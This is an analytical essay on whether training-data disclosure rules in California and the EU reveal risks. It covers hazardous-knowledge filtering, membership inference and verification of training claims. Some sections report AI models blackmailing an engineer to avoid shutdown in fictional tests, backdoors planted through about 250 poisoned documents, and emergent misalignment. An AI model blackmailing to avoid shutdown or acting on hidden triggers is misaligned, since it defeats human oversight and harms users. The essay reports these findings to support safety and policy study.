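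The template is more informative about private information, because the source of the data is a good guide to how private it is. A woman who has told a chatbot about her divorce can find out whether the developer trained the model on users' conversations, but not whether the model might repeat her story to a stranger. That depends partly on two things the template doesn't require developers to disclose: which details they removed before training and how often the remaining ones appeared. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

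For detecting bias, the summary is most useful for suggesting what to test. Providers describe the languages in the data and, where this information is readily available, regional or demographic characteristics. A bank with Latvian customers would have good reason to be careful with a model whose summary mentioned no Latvian text. The bank still wouldn't know whether the model treated Latvian speakers unfairly, but it could find out fairly easily by submitting the same loan applications in Latvian and another language.

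### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

Much of the science that could help someone make a weapon is lawful to publish, so it ends up in training data collected from the web. Developers mostly respond by teaching the model in post-training to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and people can often get it out with cleverly worded prompts or a little further training. Developers could instead remove the material before the model learns it.

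O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used all the data for one model, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

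The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list. If it found at least two, a small language model classified the document as being about dangerous or ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first had caught, about 8% of those in the main part of pretraining. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

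The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder version of a test about biology relevant to weapons. Researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods.

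These results are impressive, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge their limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a web search tool put it in the prompt. None of the defences they tried held up when an attacker both supplied such information and trained the model further. The models were small and weren't trained as chatbots, and the test used fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. An attacker who can train a model on 300 million tokens can probably train it on more, although good material would be expensive to assemble.

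Anthropic found a much smaller effect when it removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of a model whose size it gave only as "medium". *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that would do well on the test. The team also didn't test whether further training could restore the knowledge.

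Chen and colleagues built several filters and first tested them on artificial documents. The filter that did best on these was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper filter had flagged. This combination left the model with slightly more hazardous knowledge than no filtering, but the cheaper filter worked better alone. A developer could truthfully describe either arrangement as using AI classifiers to remove information about weapons, so that description wouldn't show whether the filtering had worked.

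Filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so they lost less harmless text. Their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, though today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

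Filtering training data can also fail to remove the knowledge it targets. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes how researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it could still predict some properties of these viruses, about as well as a different model trained on unfiltered data. A little further training also restored some of what the filter had removed. The predictions were too poor to be much use to anyone building a weapon. Still, the developers could truthfully state that they excluded human viruses, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the model had no knowledge of them.

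O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how they judged the results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI had said that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of one model's training data.

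The EU template wouldn't force developers to say much more. The Commission gives "scientific text" as an example of a type of content, and that label fits a collection of biology papers whether or not it includes the dangerous ones. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part, but a phrase such as "automated quality and safety filters" would probably be enough.

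### Malicious documents

A developer may also train on harmful documents without knowing it. A saboteur could publish documents in the hope that a developer will collect them and that its model will learn a hidden behaviour from them. The behaviour would appear only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that the saboteur's documents would need to make up a fixed share of the training data. That would make larger models harder to sabotage, because they train on more text.

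*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough.

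The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was harmless. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the team planted a more worrying one, complying with harmful requests, and the number of malicious examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another hidden behaviour. The study tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, so the number of malicious examples needed could be different for the largest commercial models.

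For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They would be an even smaller part of a commercial dataset. If each document had 1,000 tokens and the developer trained on 10 trillion, the share would be:

250 × 1,000 = 250,000 malicious tokens

250,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.000000025, or 0.0000025%

The malicious documents make up one token in 40 million of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If all of that text were public, the EU's 3% threshold for naming a public dataset would be 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 million times the size of the malicious documents.

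A longer list of domains wouldn't help much, because the documents might be on a respectable website. The developer presumably doesn't know about them, so it could honestly omit them from its summary. Even an outsider with access to all the data would have to recognise them among billions of others. At most, a developer could usefully disclose whether it looks for such material and how well its search finds examples that its own staff have planted.

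### Narrow or harmless-looking data

Developers know much more about their post-training data, because they choose it deliberately and it is small enough to examine closely. But they can't always predict its effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and others took a model that already had safety training and trained it further on code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code, such as "I am bored". This is called emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow task can make a model act against its developers' intentions across a wide range of subjects. Other researchers later produced the same effect by training on risky financial advice.

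In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used training data that looks much more innocent. They took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and made two datasets, one with the answers users rated highest and one with those they rated lowest. Training on the lowest-rated answers did more damage, but even the highest-rated ones made models somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions.

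One explanation is that a model trained on bad advice picks up the character of someone who would give it. Another is that any further training can partly erase earlier safety training, which would help explain why training on good chemistry answers also did harm. Zhang and colleagues don't settle which is right, but they found that misalignment generally increased as a model learned the narrow data more thoroughly. An accurate summary of these datasets as source code, financial advice or scientific text would give readers no reason to worry.

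Subliminal learning can pass a trait from one model to another through data that doesn't mention the trait. Alex Cloud and others instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model can also become misaligned by training on well-behaved reasoning that a misaligned model wrote.

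The EU's rule on naming the models behind synthetic data would not fully solve this problem, though it seems well suited to it. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual instruction, and a provider would not have to disclose that instruction.

Subliminal learning may not be much of a danger in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same opening instructions as in training. Without any opening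 instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% for a model that had never seen the numbers.

Nief and colleagues studied models whose weights anyone can download. In the original experiments, the effect also appeared in OpenAI's models, which were fine-tuned through a service whose methods the company doesn't disclose, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same explanation applies. If it does, the same numbers can be harmless or harmful depending on how the developer trains on them. Neither the California law nor the EU template covers the training method.

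### Examples of good behaviour

Developers also use post-training data to make models behave better, and the details of that data matter too. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its models. In one set of experiments, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples of an assistant behaving well, then measured how often it misbehaved in three of these fictional tests.

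| Examples added to training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptation in situations like the tests | 15% |
| Similar situations, but the assistant says more about its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, without a final rewrite | 19% |
| The same kind of advice, rewritten to fit Anthropic's principles | About 1% |

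The last two datasets differed only in whether Claude had revised its answers one more time. Both were synthetic text from a named model, so their entries in the EU template would be identical. The better one contained about 3 million tokens, compared with trillions in a large model's pretraining data. These are one company's results on its own models, and they cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour. But they are strong evidence that a reader can't judge post-training data by its source and type.

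Pretraining data can also affect behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without the extra documents. After both had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

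Stories about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model not to behave that way. A reader who knew exactly what the developer had added could therefore still have guessed wrong about the finished model. However, answers to two-option questions are only a rough guide to how a model would act.

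The order of training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. The EU template doesn't require providers to say which data they used at which stage.

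### Two models with the same summary

Suppose a company releases two language models, Ash and Birch, each trained on 8 trillion tokens of text in the same languages. The company fills in the EU template truthfully for both, and the two summaries are identical except for the names.

| Entry in both summaries | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Common Crawl, selected with "automated quality and safety filters" | The filters removed most of the hazardous biology | The filters missed most of it |
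| The same scraped domains and collection dates | No malicious documents | 250 malicious documents on one of the listed sites |
| Synthetic text generated by the same named model | Example answers that give good ethical reasons | Example answers without the final rewrite |
| Illegal content removed with "keyword lists and classifiers" | Staff checked a sample and fixed the gaps | Nobody checked |

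Birch could give more help than Ash to someone making a weapon, is more likely to misbehave when it works on its own, and may have a hidden behaviour that its developer has never seen. But a customer who read both training data summaries carefully would have no reason to prefer Ash. California's less detailed summary wouldn't help her either.

The example slightly understates what the template can reveal, because it leaves out the optional boxes for further comments. A company proud of Ash's filters would probably describe them there. But the company doesn't have to explain why Birch's box is empty, and many careful developers will leave theirs empty too.

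A developer can also deliberately make two versions of a model differ in how dangerous they are, even though both have the same training data. In July 2026 Anthropic described a method for confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) to separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A company could switch these parts on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. A summary of the training data that listed hazardous science would then make the public version look more dangerous than it was.

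### What tests of the finished model show

A tester could discover most of the differences between Ash and Birch without knowing anything about their data, by asking both models about hazardous biology and putting them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Tests measure the combined effect of the data, filters and training methods, so they reveal much more about dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour than any summary of the data does. They are much less reliable for hidden behaviours. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary testing can miss these because the tester would have to happen upon the phrase that triggers them.

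Test scores can be misleading in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on a popular four-option test of hazardous biology by always choosing the longest answer. They had to remove many questions, or hide the options, before they could trust the results.

Information about training data can show when a good test score overstates a model's safety. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios resembling its own blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, the model still misbehaved far more often than some later Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues now consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic disclosed the training voluntarily, and neither law would have required it to.

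Knowing how a developer made a model safe can also help predict whether the safety will last. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data and those with the best post-training safeguards appeared about equally safe on ordinary tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers then trained both kinds further on harmless encyclopedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. The post-training safeguards soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Outsiders can run this experiment if the developer publishes the model's weights. Otherwise, they usually have to rely on what the developer tells them.

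A summary has a clearer advantage over testing the model when using the data is itself the harm. If a company trained on private messages without permission, the people who wrote them have a complaint even if the model never repeats them. No test of the model's behaviour can rule out that the company used those messages.

### More informative fields

O'Brien and colleagues' complaint about developers' vagueness could become a new section of the EU template almost unchanged. Providers would state what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed and how they measured the effect. The last item is probably the most important, because Anthropic's failed filter would have looked good on the first three. Different additions would help with the other dangers.

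| Danger | What the EU template requires | What would tell readers more |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | A general description of measures | How much the developer found, and what share of known examples its filter catches |
| Private information | Whether it used user data, and from which services | How often the model repeats personal details in a standard test |
| Bias | Languages; demographic details if readily available | Test results for different languages and groups |
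| Hazardous knowledge | Nothing specific | Subjects filtered, share of data removed, and test scores with and without filtering |
| Malicious documents | Nothing | Whether the developer searches for them, and how many planted examples it finds |
| Bad behaviour from post-training | Sources, and the models that generated synthetic data | What the data should teach, whether they resemble published tests, and results on tests they don't resemble |

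Measuring what a filter does would be expensive, because a developer has to train one model with it and another without. Each of Tice's 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. No company would train its largest model twice for this, but it could run the comparison on small models. If Rathi and Radford are right that filtering works better at larger sizes, the results would tend to understate the benefit for the largest model.

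Developers would also have to be careful about how much they revealed. A full list of the documents a filter removed would help people find dangerous science, and O'Brien and colleagues kept their own filtered data private for safety reasons. Disclosing the share of documents removed and the change in test scores carries much less risk.

These figures should also be easier for companies to accept than a longer list of sources. Most of them measure how well a filter or a model performs, so a developer could publish them without naming any datasets.

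## Whether anyone can check that a disclosure is true

Readers would have to trust a developer's figures about its filters, as they already do with the summaries. Checking a summary means finding out whether the developer used all the data it listed and whether the list is complete. Shen and colleagues call these precision and recall, and consider recall very difficult to check.

A disclosure can list data the developer never trained on, which is a failure of precision, or omit data it did train on, which is a failure of recall. Omissions are harder to check. If a developer listed licensed textbooks that it had bought but never trained on, an outsider could look for signs that the model had learned from them. If it left out a collection of pirated novels, an outsider would first have to suspect the novels, and even after testing them would not know what else was missing. Developers also have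 more to gain from leaving data out than from inventing it, because somebody might sue over the data they leave out.

### Testing a single document

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it tends to predict text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular document was in the training data:

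1. The tester runs the document through the model and records how probable the model considered each token that actually came next.
2. The tester combines these probabilities into a score. The simplest score is the average error, called the loss, which is low when the model predicts the document well.
3. The tester chooses a threshold and flags every document that scores better than it.
4. The tester tries the method on documents whose history is known. The true-positive rate is the share of used documents it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused documents it wrongly flags.

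Any model can predict a nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text. Testers adjust for this, for example by comparing the loss with another model's or with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

Even a test with few false alarms can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose a writers' association tests 10,000 documents, and the developer used 100 of them. If the test flags 5% of the used documents and 1% of the rest, it will flag 5 documents that the developer used and 99 that it didn't.

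| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Documents tested | 100 | 9,900 |
| Documents flagged | 5 | 99 |

Share of flags that are right = 5 ÷ (5 + 99) = 4.8%

About 95% of the association's accusations would be false. If the developer had used half of the documents, the same test would flag 250 used and 50 unused documents, and 83% of the accusations would be right. Researchers often test equal numbers of used and unused documents, which makes their methods look more reliable than they would be in practice. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticized earlier work for neglecting false alarms, even though most real-life candidates were never in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed judging a test by how many used items it catches when it wrongly flags no more than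 one unused item in a thousand.

### Results on language models

Some early tests of whether a language model had been trained on a document looked promising because the comparison was unfair. Researchers treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used in training and articles from 2023 onwards as unused, so the two groups also differed in age. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random used document above a random unused one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and one well-known test reached about 0.7.

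*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the articles used in training with older articles the model had never trained on. The test still scored 0.7, so it had been distinguishing old articles from new ones. Another team wrote a simple program that checked only which words appeared in an article, without using the model. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than any published test had done.

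With fairer comparisons, the tests did much worse. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five of them on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. Developers usually train a model on each document only about once, among an enormous number of others, so it leaves little trace. The documents used in training also overlap with those that weren't. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data.

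These tests might have been too weak. A stronger method trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, to learn how much difference the document makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under normal training conditions, the AUC still never reached 0.7. For one model, they examined the 1,000 highest-scoring texts from a pool, half of which the model had trained on. It had trained on 713 of the 1,000, so the method was wrong about more than a quarter of the texts it ranked most likely to be training data.

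This method would require training 128 copies of a leading commercial model, which nobody outside a large company could afford. Outsiders would have to rely on cheaper tests, which are unlikely to do better. Detection is easier when a model sees the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Newer research is not much more encouraging. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text a model had already seen with text due to come later in the same training run, to make the two sets as similar as possible. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six tests did significantly better than chance. With a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the texts the model had seen, so the 5% in the writers' association example is generous.

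*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best test averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. One of the oldest and simplest, which compares the model with a compression program, did as well as any. The tests improved as models grew to 13 billion parameters but barely improved after that, so they may not work better on the largest commercial models.

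Curated mathematics problems were an exception. On the largest model, the compression test separated school maths problems used in training from unused ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. This could help safety, because it suggests that outsiders can sometimes catch a developer training on the questions used to evaluate its model. But Shi and colleagues also found that some scores shifted by as much as 0.42, in either direction, when the used and unused texts differed in kind. Someone testing a commercial model often can't be sure that the texts are of the same kind.

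### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence that a model was trained on any one document can add up to strong evidence across many documents. Maini and colleagues proposed a method called dataset inference that combines evidence in this way. For example, a novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books collects passages from the published books and from unpublished drafts in the same style, which the developer can't have seen. A neutral expert runs both sets through the model and applies many membership tests. The expert uses half of the passages to learn which tests work for this kind of writing, then uses the other half to check whether the model predicts the published passages better than the drafts.

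About 1,000 passages were enough for the method to detect the Pythia models' training data in every part of the Pile, by a fairly lenient statistical standard. It raised no false alarms when neither of the two sets being compared had been used in training. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that membership inference still works on language models, but only when the tester has many documents.

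An audit can detect that a model trained on part of a collection without identifying most of the documents used. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested collections of 100 scientific papers, half of which a 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on. They detected training data in every collection, but when they limited errors to about 10% of the papers they named, they could identify fewer than 10% of the papers the model had trained on. A publisher might therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without being able to say which articles.

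Fine-tuning data is easier to detect. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on medical questions and answers, and detected 53% of the records used, at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 15.6% of the scientific papers. They could compare the model with the version before fine-tuning. Outsiders can do the same when a company adapts a public model, but usually not when it adapts its own.

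*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of these methods can produce proof. To know the false-positive rate, one would have to retrain the model without the documents and see how it behaved. Comparing a published novel with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem. Reviewers quote the novel and fans retell its plot, so a model that never trained on the novel itself may still predict it better than the drafts.

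This is a convincing objection to treating a test result as proof in court. It matters less to a regulator deciding which of thirty developers to question first, because the regulator can ask questions on much weaker evidence.

Nearly all these tests also need the probabilities that the model assigns to text the tester supplies. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but companies that sell access to a chatbot usually don't provide them. Maini and colleagues assume that a court or other authority would obtain the probabilities.

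### Completing text that was not in the data

A chatbot's ability to continue an article word for word doesn't always prove that the article was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 150,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, whose second half it produced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

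The main reason was that near-copies had survived, such as a famous quotation with different punctuation. When the researchers also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage.

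The researchers then produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between capitals and lower case. After a little further training on these copies, models could reproduce the original texts exactly or almost exactly, even though the new data contained no long sequence of tokens from the originals.

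Developers commonly count a text as part of their training data if the data contains a long enough sequence of words or tokens from it. By that definition, a developer could train on scrambled copies of an article and truthfully deny having used it. An honest developer could also delete an article from its data and still be accused of using it, because its model had learned the text from quotations elsewhere. Neither California nor the EU has had to settle what "used" means for a single document, because neither requires developers to answer questions about individual documents.

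Liu's passages were only a few lines long, but a model that reproduces several pages of a novel almost certainly learned from the text in some form. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of evidence as sound. A model's failure to reproduce a text, however, proves very little. Hayes and colleagues' strongest test correctly identified 713 training texts, and they estimated that even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 attempts.

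### Marks placed in advance

An author can avoid much of the statistical difficulty by marking a text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers. The publisher later checks how probable the model considers the real number and ranks it against the others. If the model has never seen the number, its rank is a matter of luck:

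Chance of a false accusation ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

Here *N* is how many numbers the publisher could have chosen, and *k* is the lowest rank it will accept as evidence. If there are a billion possible numbers and the publisher accuses the developer only when the real number ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because it chose the number at random itself.

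But a poor rank doesn't clear the developer. A number that appears only once may leave no trace in the model, and a developer could remove such numbers while cleaning its data. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a mark that should be harder to remove because it replaces some of the words in the text, though many novelists would object to a program changing their words. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on marked books and could then detect the books by comparing as few as six used records with six unused ones. Fine-tuning makes detection easier, so the mark would probably be harder to find in pretraining data.

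Marks can't help with anything already online. An author whose books have circulated on pirate sites since 2015 can mark only new editions, and a developer can keep using the old ones.

### Proofs of training data

The methods described so far start with a text and test whether the model learned from it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) proposes starting with the developer's own records. In this scheme, the developer gives a verifier a complete account of the training, and the verifier checks whether the training it describes could have produced the finished model.

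1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will set the model's starting weights. This stops it from secretly starting with a model it has already trained on something else.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the checkpoints, data, code and settings.
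4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data recorded just before it unusually well. Models temporarily remember what they have just seen, so false entries should stand out.
5. The verifier can also repeat a few stretches of the training and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint.

This is the only method here that addresses recall directly. If the recorded data fully explain how the weights changed from one checkpoint to the next, the model probably wasn't also trained on undisclosed data, such as a library of novels. Choi and her colleagues found that their checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including the known attacks on the earlier proof-of-learning scheme.

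Measuring how well checkpoints predict a sample of the data takes little compute compared with training. Repeating a stretch of training takes as much compute as it did the first time, so a verifier would repeat only a few stretches. The developer also has to store many checkpoints of a very large model and keep exact records from the start of training, so it can't produce a proof for a model it trained without those checkpoints and records.

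The main weakness of checking a disclosure by repeating the training is that small omissions can be missed. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights, and the verifier has to allow some difference. A few hundred undeclared documents could probably go undetected as a result, and about 250 can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The verifier would also have to confirm that the model it examined is the one the company sells.

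The verifier sees the data and the weights, which developers most want to keep secret. Cryptographers have worked on proofs of training that would reveal neither. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and three colleagues published one for a network with 10 million parameters, and it took about 15 minutes to prove a single step of training. The Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps. Proving that many at the same rate would take about four years, even for the 10-million-parameter network, which is a thousand times smaller than a fairly modest language model.

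### Inspecting the data

An inspector who can open the training data can search for a particular book, count the tokens, and take a random sample to look for sources the summary left out, rather than infer these things from the model's behaviour. But a large dataset is too big to read, so she has to rely on searches. Ten trillion tokens, for example, is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read without a break. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training may search only for exact wording and miss altered copies. She also has to trust that the company has shown her all the data it used. Training records of the kind Choi and her colleagues proposed would help her check this.

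American courts have already made some inspections possible. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors examine training data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. In a separate case, it gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual computers for searching its training data. The newspapers told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but it shows how much such an inspection depends on the company being inspected.

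### Bartz v. Anthropic

The lawsuit that ended in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the clearest example of what legal compulsion can reveal. The writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024. Anthropic had to hand over internal documents, and its employees had to answer questions under oath. Judge William Alsup described what the evidence showed in a June 2025 ruling.

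In 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and then at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis. In 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate library. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the originals away.

Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, and so was scanning books Anthropic had bought. But he found that fair use did not cover downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Anthropic agreed to settle before a trial over those copies. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each.

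The document Anthropic published under AB 2013 a few months later named no datasets, so nobody could have learned from it that the company had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Comparing the document with the ruling is a little unfair, because the ruling was largely about how Anthropic obtained and kept the books, including pirated copies it kept after deciding not to train on them. A company could therefore publish an accurate summary of its training data without mentioning books that it downloaded illegally but never used for training.

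Litigation is also a limited way to check disclosures. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and notes that copyright holders must first prove that a company used their work, which secrecy makes especially difficult. An author needs a plausible claim before a court will order a company to hand over its files. Court orders often keep what the lawyers find confidential, and a settlement usually ends the search. People also tend to sue when money is at stake, so lawsuits are much better at uncovering pirated novels than at finding out whether a developer removed dangerous biology papers.

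### Which claims can be checked

The table compares what an outsider can check today with what someone could check with access to the developer's data and records.

| Claim | From outside | With access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's crawler visited a website | The site's owner can look for the named crawler in its server logs, though a visit doesn't prove training | Crawling records |
| The developer used a named dataset | A pooled test may work, if the tester has similar unused text and the model's probabilities | Search the data |
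| The developer did not use a particular book | Can't be confirmed; a mark or a long word-for-word passage may disprove it | Search the data, after deciding what counts as a match |
| The text falls within a stated size range | Can't be checked | Count the tokens |
| The developer licensed certain data | A licensor could confirm or deny it | Contracts |
| The developer removed hazardous material | Tests of the model's knowledge give a rough idea | Filtering code, samples and test results |
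| The developer left nothing out | Can't be checked | Training records and repeated stretches of training could expose large omissions, but not reliably small ones |

Nobody has yet shown that any method can check the last claim for a leading commercial model. An employee who knows what the company left out may be a better check than any technical method, if she can report it safely.

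## Measures that could make disclosure reduce risk

An employee who knows that a summary is false can help only if she can report it safely and someone acts on her report. Most other proposals for improving disclosure have the same limitation. Each fixes one or two of the five steps between publishing a summary and reducing harm, but still depends on the other steps working.

### Looking up a single work

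A lookup service would fix the first step, which is disclosing the right information. A photographer could submit a picture or a web address and learn whether the training data contained it or something very similar. Neither the California law nor the EU template lets people check this.

A few lookup tools already exist. Have I Been Trained?, which the company Spawning launched in 2022, lets artists search the image links in LAION-5B. BigCode, an open project that trains models to write software, lets programmers check whether its dataset includes their code and ask for its removal from future versions. The lookup in the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement did the most good, because authors who found their works on the list could claim payment.

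In each of these cases, the data were already public or a lawsuit had exposed them. Searching a commercial developer's private data would be technically harder, but probably not very expensive. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, a search index that finds exact phrases among trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second and needs about 7 bytes of storage per token:

10 trillion tokens × 7 bytes = 70 terabytes

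Storing that much data costs perhaps a few thousand dollars a month. Finding paraphrases and altered pictures would cost more, and so would hiring staff to handle disputed answers.

The main objection is that people could misuse the service. A rival could submit millions of queries to map the dataset, and a stranger could search for a neighbour's name alongside an illness. A neutral operator could limit the number of queries and ask people to show a connection to the work or the person, although this would make the service slower. The operator would also rely on an index supplied by the developer, who could hide data by leaving it out.

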